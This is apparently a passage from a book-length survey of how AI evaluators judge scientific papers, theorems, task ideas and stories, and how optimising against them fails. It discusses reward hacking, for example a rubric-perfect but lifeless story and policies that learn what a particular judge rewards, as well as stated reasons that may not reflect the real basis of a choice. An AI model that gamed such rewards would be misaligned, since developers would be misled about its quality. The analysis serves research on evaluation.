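GenJam's ratings were scarce because someone had to produce each one for the program. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by treating citations, which researchers had already made for other reasons, as the scientific community's verdict on a paper.

The dataset pairs papers from the same subfield and a similar date, drawn from 2.1 million papers posted up to 2024. It includes a pair only if the citation counts differ by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. This leaves 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics. Without the matching by subfield and date, a model could score well just by learning that older papers and papers in large fields get more citations.

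The researchers used these pairs to train language models called Scientific Judge. The model sees two papers' titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. During training it answers eight times for each pair. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If six of the eight are right, training discourages each wrong answer three times as strongly as it encourages each right one. If all eight are right, the pair has no effect on training.

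The reward depends only on the final choice, so the model's written reasons may not be what determined that choice. In one example, the model picks a paper on an optimisation algorithm, and its written reason is that such algorithms stay useful for longer than methods for producing training data. The model may have learned that pattern, or the reason may only sound plausible, like those of the chemists who named properties that did not predict their choices.

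For testing, Tong and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times. Independent guesses would therefore succeed 25% of the time, and a model that always named the first paper would score zero. The table shows the results for a model with 30 billion parameters:

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| More citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
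| More citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Higher review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| More attention online | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| More citations, biology | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model from OpenAI, scored 81.6% on the main test without this training. The trained model's lead was 11 pairs out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. The trained model led in physics and mathematics but trailed in computer science. The gain from training was larger, at 13 points.

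The test on papers from 2025 comes closest to a forecast, because some of them appeared after the underlying model was released and so could not have been in its training data. On 194 pairs from September to December 2025, accuracy still rose from 69.6% to 81.4%. Author reputation doesn't seem to explain the gains either, since the model isn't given authors' names and also improved on pairs of papers linked to the same professor.

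Transfer between fields was weaker. When Tong and colleagues trained the model only on the 75,530 pairs from computer science, overall accuracy rose to 76.4%, about half the gain from the full set. In computer science, accuracy rose by 9.3 points, compared with 10.1 from the full set. The shortfall in the other fields therefore seems to come more from the lack of examples in those fields than from the smaller number of pairs. The gain in biology, a field missing from the training data, was 9 pairs out of 160.

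The tests also leave out the hard cases. The main test only pairs papers whose citation counts differ by at least 32 and by at least 50%. For the ICLR test, the researchers removed the papers on which reviewers disagreed most, then kept only the top and bottom tenth of the rest. An accuracy of 88.5% on those pairs does not show that the model could choose between two good papers, which the NeurIPS committees found hard.

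### What changes when importance means citations

Tong and colleagues define the potential impact of a paper p as the number of citations it can expect over all future years:

```
I(p) = E[c1(p)] + E[c2(p)] + E[c3(p)] + ...

ct(p) = new citations of p in year t after publication
E     = expected value
```

Measuring importance by citations lets someone forecast it and later check the forecast. It also settles questions that a scientist might want to leave open. A citation that disputes a result counts as much as one that builds on it, and a convenient dataset can outrank a deep theorem with few readers. The definition covers citations in all future years, but the labels count only those received so far, so a paper whose importance emerges late may be mislabelled.

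The definition also makes a paper's value depend on other researchers' behaviour. Of two equally good ideas, the one on a more fashionable topic counts as more important because more people are available to cite it. Matching papers by subfield during training reduces this problem, but topics within a subfield also vary in popularity. This bias may be acceptable to a funder who wants to know what researchers will take up, but it would systematically mislead someone looking for neglected problems.

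Tong and colleagues appeal to Hume's idea of a joint verdict by qualified judges. But anyone who publishes a paper can cite another, so citations combine the judgements of people whose qualifications nobody has checked.

### Ideas that only models judged

The researchers then used a smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge to train a generator called Scientific Thinker. Given the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper, the generator writes the title and abstract of a follow-up study. It writes eight versions, and Scientific Judge compares every pair, making 28 comparisons. Each version's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Scientific Judge can only choose between two ideas, so this method gives each idea a score relative to the others in its group.

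To test the generator, Tong and colleagues asked three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) which of two ideas would get more citations, and took the majority vote. The trained 30-billion-parameter generator beat its untrained version in 81.5% of cases. A generator trained with an evaluator that was not trained on the citation pairs beat the untrained version in 73.0% of cases. The citation data therefore added 8.5 points, and most of the improvement above 50% did not need it. For papers published after the training period, the difference was larger (83.0% compared with 70.5%).

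The generator also competed against the three language models that supplied the votes, and its average win rate rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2% after. A better reason to trust the votes is that the majority picked the more cited paper in 84.4% of pairs of published papers. But a published abstract usually describes completed work, while the generator's abstracts describe work that nobody has tried. Si and colleagues found that even human experts rated AI-generated ideas too highly before anyone had tried them. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the ideas by experiment, so the win rates show that models predict more citations for the ideas, not that the ideas are good.

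### What mathematicians single out

Scientific Judge doesn't reveal its criterion. A simpler model can, if someone chooses the features and keeps the weights readable. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, fitted such a model to selections that mathematicians had made in Mathlib, the main library of theorems for the Lean proof assistant. Gangloff used 237,115 theorems and three labels, each of which records the choices of a different group:

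- Marked: the contributors who wrote a file list the theorem among its main results (3,205 theorems).
- Listed: the theorem appears on one of four lists, such as a list of 100 famous theorems or an undergraduate curriculum.
- Named: the theorem's description gives it a name, as with Fermat's little theorem (1,684 theorems).

Each theorem has a profile of 15 features that a program can compute as soon as someone has stated and proved it. Some describe the statement, such as its length, its number of hypotheses, and how surprising a language model finds its wording. Others describe the proof, including the ratio of its length to the statement's, the longest chain of earlier results beneath it (its dependency height), and how many subfields it draws on. Gangloff converts each feature to a percentile within the theorem's subfield, because a long proof in one subfield may be short in another.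 The model is:

```
P(group singles out x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w1·f1(x) + ... + w15·f15(x))))
```

This is the Bradley-Terry curve with a fixed threshold in place of the rival candidate. The number b reflects how often the group singles out anything at all.

Gangloff measures success by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen selected theorem above a randomly chosen unselected one. Suppose two marked theorems score 0.9 and 0.4, and three unmarked ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes six pairs, and the marked theorem is ahead in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average. The results for Mathlib, calculated within subfields and averaged, are:

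| Ranking by | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of proof length to statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Dependency height | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The whole profile predicts what these groups select better than any single feature does, so hand-written measures that rely on one quantity miss part of what the groups select. Adding how often later theorems use a result barely improves the prediction. This is useful for an automated search, which has to decide which results to keep before anyone has used them.

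An AUROC of 0.783 is still modest for a search that keeps only a few candidates. About 1.4% of the library's theorems are marked, so a typical batch of 1,000 would contain about 14 marked theorems, and the average one would rank below more than 200 unmarked ones.

The judge in the table is a language model that rates, from 0 to 9, how significant a theorem would seem to mathematicians. For about 24,000 of the theorems, Gangloff also gave it the proof. It then did about as well as the features on marked and named theorems, and better on the lists (0.820 compared with 0.775). Gangloff's explanation is that the judge has information about which results people teach and survey, which a theorem's structure can't show. If the judge had only memorized famous statements, it would also have beaten the features on named theorems, but it didn't. Adding the features to this judge improved its results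 for all three groups, so the two seem to detect partly different things.

### One set of weights for three groups

Gangloff then tested whether the groups value the same things. The method fits one set of shared weights, plus a small deviation for each group, and measures how much of each group's signal remains without the deviation:

```
share kept = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with own weights − 0.5)

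Marked:  (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 91%
Listed:  (0.829 − 0.5) / (0.833 − 0.5) = 99%
Named:   (0.822 − 0.5) / (0.830 − 0.5) = 98%
```

The shared weights favour theorems that are new compared with earlier results and whose proofs are long relative to their statements, depend on a deep chain of results, and draw on several subfields. These tendencies have clear exceptions, such as the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved in a few lines.

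Even when the shares are high, the groups mostly select different theorems. For any two labels, only 3 to 10% of the theorems with at least one of them have both. The groups select theorems for similar measurable properties, but the 15 features can't capture differences in taste that depend on anything else.

Separate weights for each subfield predicted no better than pooled weights, and they did slightly worse for marked theorems. Individual mathematicians did differ, however. Gangloff took 500 prolific authors, split each one's papers into two halves, and estimated weights for each half from the results the author chose to state in introductions. An author's deviations from the shared weights correlated at 0.15 to 0.27 between the halves, compared with 0.01 for halves from different authors. Personal taste was therefore real but weak, and including it improved the AUROC by only 0.008.

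The shared weights also partly worked outside Mathlib. They scored 0.769 on a list of 100 famous theorems in Metamath, a library built by another community, while weights fitted to Metamath scored 0.778. The features did much worse on ordinary papers, where most of a proof's dependencies are implicit. Statement features alone scored 0.529 at predicting which results authors put in their introductions, and a language-model judge scored 0.669.

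### Close variants and new definitions

A program that generates theorems often has to choose between several versions of the same result. To test this kind of choice, Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 selected theorems, such as special cases, weaker versions and routine generalisations, and kept those that a program could prove. With trivial variants removed, the features ranked the original theorem first in 62% of groups, compared with 26% for random choice.

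However, most of that success came from a leak. One feature measured how surprising a theorem was given the preceding text in the file, and the author of that text had been leading up to the real theorem. Without such features, the real theorem came first in 33% of all groups, compared with 21% for random choice. Even this small advantage mostly reflected how the language model wrote its variants. Gangloff fitted the weights without one type of variant and without features that counted a theorem's arguments, then tested them on the omitted type. The weights ranked the real theorem above a weaker version 55% of the time, and above a special case only 16% of the time.

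This is a serious limitation for a search, because every theorem in Mathlib is one that somebody considered worth including. The labels therefore distinguish main results from other useful results, but include few examples of the junk that a generator like AM produces. Scientific Judge has a similar gap, since researchers chose to write up and post every paper in its training data.

Definitions were also hard to judge. Mathlib's contributors mark 2,735 of 43,306 definitions as main ones. The features available at the start predicted these with an AUROC of only 0.609, and the language-model judge reached 0.549. Later use was a better predictor, at 0.677, but a definition's form barely predicted how much people would later use it. The weights for theorems did barely better than chance on definitions, at 0.522. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for what they contain and definitions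 for what they make possible.

### Searching for the measure itself

Gangloff chose the features by hand and learned only the weights. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, tried to learn the whole formula. They built FERMAT, an environment in which a program develops a mathematical theory step by step. The program can create definitions and conjectures or send a conjecture to an automatic prover, using actions modelled on HR's production rules. A measure of interestingness, written as a short Python program, guides the choice of what to develop next.

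Their method for finding that program, EvoAbstract, is itself an evolutionary search. A language model (GPT-4o-mini) reads some of the best measures so far and writes new ones, and FERMAT runs each to see how it performs. Every eight rounds, the language model also extracts useful pieces of code from the successful measures and stores them for reuse. Without this step, the method is essentially FunSearch, an earlier system for evolving programs.

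A measure's score is the average number of items from a fixed list that it helps FERMAT rediscover in 60 seconds. For number theory, the list contains 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. For a finite field with 27 elements (a small number system with its own addition and multiplication), it contains 67. The averages from three starting points were:

| Measure | Zero, successor and equality | Basic arithmetic | Finite field |
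|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's measures with equal weights | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Best single HR measure | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The best single measure from HR favours concepts that take few steps to construct. The evolved measures did better, especially when the search started from basic arithmetic, where FERMAT used them to reach powers and prime numbers. Storing pieces of code, as EvoAbstract does, did not clearly help. FunSearch did better from two of the three starting points, and EvoAbstract's results from basic arithmetic varied widely over only four runs.

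This approach can give credit to a dull concept that leads to something valuable, which is hard to do when labelling concepts one at a time. But a discovery that isn't on the textbook list gets no credit, however good it is, so the search favours measures that lead back to known mathematics. The list includes Goldbach's conjecture, which AM's rules rated "cute but useless". Tsoukalas and colleagues report that even their best measures could overrate concepts that people don't find very interesting, such as equality, which is useful early on but later led the program to produce many redundant or empty statements.

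### Choosing whose choices to learn from

Boden argued that programmers had to express a value clearly before a program could apply it. That is no longer always true. Scientific Judge predicts citations fairly well, although nobody specified what makes a paper citable. A large record of past choices can replace an explicit criterion when the new candidates resemble the old ones.

The programmer still has to decide whose choices to use, which affects the result even among mathematicians who share most of their weights. When Gangloff trained a model on named theorems and used it to rank marked ones, the AUROC fell from 0.783 to 0.706. Someone building an evaluator for a research assistant might prefer the marked theorems, while someone designing a course might prefer the named ones.

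Anyone learning a criterion from past choices also has to decide what those choices are evidence of, because the same kind of choice can reflect different values. Named theorems in Mathlib tend to be substantial, while those in Metamath, apart from the ones named after people, are mostly elementary laws such as the commutative law. Mathlib's shared weights tended to rank these below ordinary theorems, with an AUROC of 0.416. Citations pose the same problem because they can reflect quality, usefulness or fashion. More data won't show which of these a model has learned to predict, because the labels are the same in each case.

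Boden's argument remains strongest for transformational creativity, where past choices may not apply. A new definition can open up a new area of mathematics, and Gangloff's features and judge were much worse at picking out Mathlib's main definitions than its main theorems. Gangloff suggests that an exploring program should accept new definitions provisionally and judge them later by how much they have helped with stating and proving theorems.

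## Asking a language model to judge

Scientific Judge learned from more than 720,000 pairs of papers, and few subjects have a record that large. A language-model judge, which is a general language model that someone prompts to score or compare candidates, seems to need no such record. Its training text already contains reviews, recommendations and complaints about almost everything people care about. It also accepts instructions that are too vague for a formula, such as "keep what is interesting". The same scoring line then seems to work for melodies, molecules and theorems:

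```
score(x) = the model's answer to "How good is x, from 1 to 10?"
```

### Keeping what is interesting

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to choose practice tasks for an agent, a program that learns to act by trial and error. Earlier methods favoured tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing. This avoids tasks that are far too easy or too hard, but an agent can keep improving at trivial variations, such as new ways of arranging cutlery. Researchers had tried to exclude these with formulas for novelty, but agents satisfied the formulas with further trivial variations.

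OMNI adds a question to a language model. The prompt describes the environment, lists the tasks the agent already does well, and asks for help in learning as many "interestingly different" skills as possible. The model then labels the other tasks as interesting or boring:

```
weight(task) = recent change in the agent's success rate
if the model labels the task boring:
    weight(task) = 0.001 × weight(task)
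P(practise task) = weight(task) / sum of all weights
```

The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. It had 15 tasks that the researchers counted as interesting, 90 boring repeats such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. If the agent were improving equally on all 105 learnable tasks, 14% of its practice would go to the interesting ones without the labels, and 99% with them. A second test used BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent follows written instructions. The table counts a task as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time:

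| How tasks were chosen | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| By change in success rate | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| By change in success rate and the model's labels | 82 | 14 | 8 |

With the labels, the agent learned more of even the boring tasks, presumably because an agent that can find wood can also collect seven pieces of it. The model's labels worked almost as well as the researchers' own division into interesting and boring tasks.

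However, that division was easy to reproduce. A programmer could remove "collect 7 wood" with a rule that ignores numbers. Zhang and colleagues also tried synonyms ("gather wood") and combinations of tasks, which are harder to catch with a rule, and the labels still helped. This is good evidence that a language model can recognise redundant tasks without anyone defining redundancy, but it doesn't show that the model can tell a worthwhile new skill from a pointless one.

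In a third test, set in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 proposed the tasks itself. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 when the program added randomly generated tasks and favoured those whose success rates were changing. But many of the random tasks were very hard, and the prompt asked GPT-4 for tasks that were learnable as well as interesting, so the gain may have come largely from tasks of more suitable difficulty.

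Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, let language models write the tasks as code for a physics simulator. The program repeats these steps:

1. It picks a random task from an archive of solved and failed tasks, and retrieves the most similar ones.
2. A language model reads them and proposes a new task that should be learnable and interesting.
3. A language model writes code for the simulated world, the reward and the test of success.
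4. A separate prompt compares the new task with similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly new.
5. An agent trains on the task. If it fails, a language model revises the task, up to a fixed number of times. The program archives the result either way.

In one run, agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, and the program then proposed a bridge with both. Faldor and colleagues justify the check in step 4 partly by claiming that language models are often better at evaluating a solution than at generating one, which is the opposite of what Boden predicted. But in the training run they illustrate, the check discarded only 1 of 23 tasks, so most of the selection must have happened in step 2, inside the generator.

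To measure what the model's sense of interestingness contributed, they removed the request for interesting tasks from step 2 and skipped step 4. In another version they removed the archive. The full program did better than both on two measures. The first places the task descriptions on a map and counts how many cells they fill. It doesn't depend on a judge, but it measures only variety, so varied but pointless tasks would also fill the map. The second counts tasks that are learnable, solved and judged interesting by a language model, which favours the version that used a language model to select for interestingness. In a study with 50 people, human assessments of whether the agent had completed a task matched the program's in 72.7% of cases. The participants weren't asked whether the tasks were worth doing.

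### A rubric for a moving story

A programmer can give the model a rubric, a written list of points to check and weigh, instead of leaving the meaning of "interesting" or "good" entirely to the model. Rubrics became a common way to train language models in 2025 and 2026. Developers were already rewarding models for correct answers in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics extend this training to open-ended questions without checkable answers.

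Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as the weighted share of points that an answer satisfies:

```
reward = (w1·c1 + ... + wk·ck) / (w1 + ... + wk)

c = 1 if the judge says the answer satisfies the point, otherwise 0
w = 1.0 for an essential point, 0.7 for an important one,
    0.3 for an optional one
```

Here is a five-point rubric for the value "this story is moving":

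| Point | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. The main character wants something specific | 0.7 |
| 2. The character loses someone or something that matters | 1.0 |
| 3. A concrete detail conveys a feeling without naming it | 1.0 |
| 4. The character makes a choice that costs something | 0.7 |
| 5. The ending changes the meaning of an earlier detail | 0.3 |

The following story satisfies all five:

> Daniel wanted to bring his mother her old piano before she died. She kept the receipt for it in a locked drawer. She died on Tuesday, while the piano was in the van. Daniel's tea went cold. On Wednesday a dealer offered him £4,000, which he needed for the rent, but he refused to sell. On Thursday he opened the drawer. On the receipt she had written "For Daniel".

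It scores 1.00, but few readers will be moved. They learn little about the mother beyond a receipt and a date of death, and the cold tea is a stock sign of grief. A sixth point could require the reader to get to know the mother, but adding "She liked crosswords and was kind to birds" would satisfy it. Like the rule for delicate pottery, the rubric can be satisfied without achieving its purpose.

It also undervalues good work. The six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn" has moved many readers, but nobody in it visibly wants or chooses anything. The story satisfies points 3 and 5, and also point 2 if the judge counts a loss that the text only implies. It scores 0.62 with point 2 and 0.35 without it, both well below the piano story's score.

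Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. The judge could then mark the piano story down for being lifeless. This method gave their best results overall, but it again depends on the unwritten sense of quality that the rubric was meant to spell out.

They trained a small model to answer medical questions with different rewards and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians:

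| Reward during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating with a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rating with a rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics clearly helped, and a language model given a good answer to work from could write them about as well as people could. But GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main tests, so the trained model may partly have learned what that judge rewards. The relative gain was up to 31% on HealthBench but only up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test, where this matters less. Generic rubrics, with points such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question, which limits how much of the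 work carries over to the next problem.

Even when the points are specific, a judge can check them wrongly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority on 83% of medical points and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-5 agreed on about 93% of both. In training, judges typically gave credit wrongly when an answer met only part of a point, implied something without stating it, or covered only the right topic. Crediting what is only implied is an error in a medical answer, but a judge equally strict about fiction would penalise the baby shoes story for leaving the loss unsaid.

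### Automated reviewers of research papers

Research papers offer a better test than stories because conferences publish their decisions. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that proposes research ideas, writes and runs the experiments, and writes the paper. Language models also judge the work. In one version the system rates its own ideas for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, and in another GPT-4o helps choose which experiments to continue. An Automated Reviewer then assesses the finished paper, using OpenAI's o4-mini to write five reviews based on the NeurIPS guidelines and combine them into a decision.

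Yamada and colleagues tested the reviewer on human-written ICLR papers. For comparison, they used the agreement between the two 2021 NeurIPS committees. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects.

| | NeurIPS committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
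| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Share of rejected papers it accepts | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it rejects | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The 2025 papers are the fairer test because they cannot have been in o4-mini's training data. The Automated Reviewer's balanced accuracy on them matches the committee's, but it accepts more bad papers and rejects fewer good ones. This difference matters in a search where most candidates are poor. Suppose 50 papers in 1,000 deserve acceptance. At the 2025 rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept 42 of them along with 494 others, so 8% of the papers it accepted would be good. A committee with the NeurIPS rates would accept 24 good papers and 162 others, or 13%. The comparison is rough, as Yamada and colleagues acknowledge, because the two conferences received different papers.

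The researchers then used the Automated Reviewer to conclude that The AI Scientist writes better papers when it runs on newer models. This conclusion assumes the reviewer is as reliable on machine-written papers as on human ones. As the only outside check, they submitted three generated papers to a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions, and one scored high enough to get in.

Results also depend heavily on which model reviews the papers. *GUIDE* (2025) reports that The AI Scientist's review procedure predicted ICLR 2025 decisions with 40.7% accuracy when it ran on DeepSeek-R1 and 61.2% when it ran on GPT-4.1-nano. With GPT-4o-mini, it tended to reject everything.

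*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) examined 8,015 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 that had both human and AI reviews, and found that human scores predicted acceptance better than AI scores did. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. For papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% and 75%. The test somewhat favors human reviewers, because the conference bases its decisions partly on their reviews.

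AI reviewers are much better at finding faults in a paper than at deciding whether to accept it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and backed by enough evidence, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The models could raise at most five points per paper, which may have kept out weaker criticisms. GPT-5.2's lead is compatible with the weaker results for verdicts, because a reviewer can check a criticism against the paper, but accepting or rejecting the paper also requires judging how much its faults and merits matter.

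### Rating ideas

Research ideas give a judge less to check, and the results vary more. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate ideas that AI had generated from the scientists' own recent papers, and 6,749 replied. The researchers gave three language-model judges the same rubric. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any dimension, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The judges' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale, and encouraging the judges to use the extremes barely changed this.

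Smaller studies with other judges disagree with each other. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) compared verdicts on which research questions were less obvious, and *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and human experts choose between research reports that an AI system had written:

| | Candidates | Judge agrees with expert | Experts agree with each other |
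|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues, best-correlated judge | 5,000 pairs of ideas, for novelty | 43% | 61% |
| *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* | 50 samples of research questions | as low as 22% | 60% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | 10 pairs of completed reports | 68% | 58% |

The 43% is below chance, probably because the judge often gave both ideas the same score. The 22% fits a tendency to break ties in favour of the model-written question. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from ten pairs, and it may reflect an easier task, since a completed report shows whether the idea worked. The 61% comes from conference reviews of papers, not ratings of these ideas, so it is only a rough guide to how much experts would have agreed here.

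Bao and colleagues also trained a small model on the scientists' ratings. It picked the more novel idea in 69% of biology pairs and 64% of social science pairs. This suggests that the information was learnable and that the general models weren't using it. But the scientists also rated ideas that resembled their own work as more feasible and more probable, and a model trained on those ratings is likely to learn the same preference.

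A judge's leniency harms a search when so many candidates get the same high score that the judge can't separate them. Adding a point to every score does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found a strong bias against the verdict "not novel", even for ideas that lacked novelty. To avoid bunched scores, researchers often ask for comparisons instead. For example, *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) has GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compare research ideas in pairs on five dimensions, including novelty and feasibility.

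### Order, length and the model's own prose

Comparisons introduce another problem, because the order of the candidates can change the verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases, and an early Claude model in 24%, usually favouring whichever answer came first. These models are out of date, but asking in both orders, as Tong and colleagues did, is still a sensible precaution.

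The same study padded answers with reworded copies of their own points to test whether the judges preferred longer answers. Two of the three judges preferred the padded answer more than 90% of the time, and the third, GPT-4, did so about 9% of the time. Researchers can keep length from distorting a test by comparing texts of similar length. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 263 such pairs, which professional evaluators had scored for creativity, style and emotional resonance.

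A preference for machine-written text is harder to remove. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human readers found little difference in quality between stories by people and stories by a language model. A language-model judge strongly favoured the machine-written stories and gave them all a perfect score for originality. The judge wasn't told who had written each story, so it must have been responding to the text. An evolutionary search that used such a judge could steadily replace human-like candidates with ones that resemble the judge's own prose.

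Some of this preference may come from the rubric instead of the judge, because fluent, complete text does well on a checklist whoever applies it. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three human readers scored Korean essays by students and four language models on 16 criteria. All three gave each model a higher average total than the students, by 9 to 31 points, though they agreed less about creativity than about the total.

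A language model judge's scores can still be informative about creative writing. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) found that a judge's novelty scores helped predict which passages expert writers preferred, but its scores for pragmaticality, or how well an expression fits its context, did not.

### A criterion nobody can read

On one view, these judges solve the problem Polanyi described, because millions of texts contain traces of the knowledge that experts can't state, and a model trained on those texts can apply it. OMNI's labels support this view, as does Gangloff's finding that a judge given the theorem and its proof did about as well as 15 chosen features. Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an automated science of the mind*, propose a similar judge for psychology that would score each round of simulated experiments for interestingness and guide the choice of the next. They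 would not rely on a single score, because it could reward superficial weirdness, and they leave the choice of questions to researchers.

The opposing view is that the criterion still exists but is now hidden in the model. Unlike the weights in QED, which anyone can look up and object to, o4-mini's criterion for a significant contribution can't be looked up. The judge's written reasons may be no better a guide to it than Scientific Judge's, and replacing the model can change the criterion without anyone deciding to. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) advises treating such judges as approximations of people's preferences, not as substitutes for expert judgement.

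A human expert's criterion is partly hidden too, but experts make different mistakes, so a panel can correct some of them. Kim and colleagues found that 21% of criticisms overlapped between pairs of AI reviewers, compared with 3% between pairs of human reviewers. Their AI reviewers were three different models, whereas the Automated Reviewer's five reviews all come from one model, so they probably overlap even more and add less than five separate opinions would.

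Without a readable criterion, the main way to check a judge is to compare its verdicts with people's. This still requires the human judgment that the judge was meant to replace, but less of it. If a judge agrees with experts about 70% of the time, roughly 900 independent expert verdicts are enough to measure that rate to within three percentage points. That is a small fraction of the 100,100 candidates in the first section's search loop.

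But the check holds only for one model, one prompt and one kind of candidate. It is also a weak test of how well the model judges the best candidates, because they are rare in a random sample and experts often disagree about them. The check matters most when the judge also guides the generator. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises papers in response to an AI reviewer, and treats the reviewer's validity as a precondition for believing that the papers improved. Even a judge that passes may become unreliable, since Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once a generator is optimised against it.

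## Testing the criterion against a strong search

Any kind of evaluator can have the faults that Zhang and colleagues expect. Developers usually test an evaluator on ordinary candidates, but a search returns the highest-scoring candidates. A candidate can score very highly because it is very good or because the evaluator overrates it, and a larger search finds more of both.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Its usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of the law in 2018, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied them to learned evaluators:

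| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score is the value plus noise, so selecting for the score also selects for noise | Of two equally good papers, the one with the more lenient reviewers wins |
| Extremal | A relation that holds for ordinary candidates breaks down for extreme ones | Theorems with long proofs tend to be more interesting, but a million lines of routine case-checking may not be |
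| Causal | The score and the value share a cause, so raising the score directly doesn't raise the value | Careful authors cite more earlier work, but adding references doesn't make a paper more careful |
| Adversarial | Someone who knows the criterion manipulates it | Researchers cite one another to raise their citation counts |

### The best of many candidates

The regressional form is simple to calculate. Suppose the candidates' values follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator's errors independently follow the same distribution, and each candidate's score is its value plus the error. This evaluator picks the better of two random candidates 75% of the time, so it would pass most tests on ordinary candidates.

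```
standard deviation of the scores = √(1² + 1²) = 1.41
expected best score among n      = 1.41 × m(n)
expected value of that candidate = half of its score

m(n) = expected highest of n draws from a standard normal curve
       m(10) = 1.54, m(1,000) = 3.24
```

The value is half the score because value and error have the same distribution, so each accounts on average for half of a high score. The table adds what a search would achieve with a perfect evaluator:

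| Candidates | Score of the best | Its value | Value with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The score overstates the value by 1.1 points for the best of 10 and by 2.3 for the best of 1,000. But the value also rises, so the larger search is still worth running. In general, the value's share of a high score is the variance of the values divided by the variance of the scores. If the errors had twice the standard deviation of the values, the share would be one fifth, and the best of 1,000 would have a score of 7.2 and a value of 1.4.

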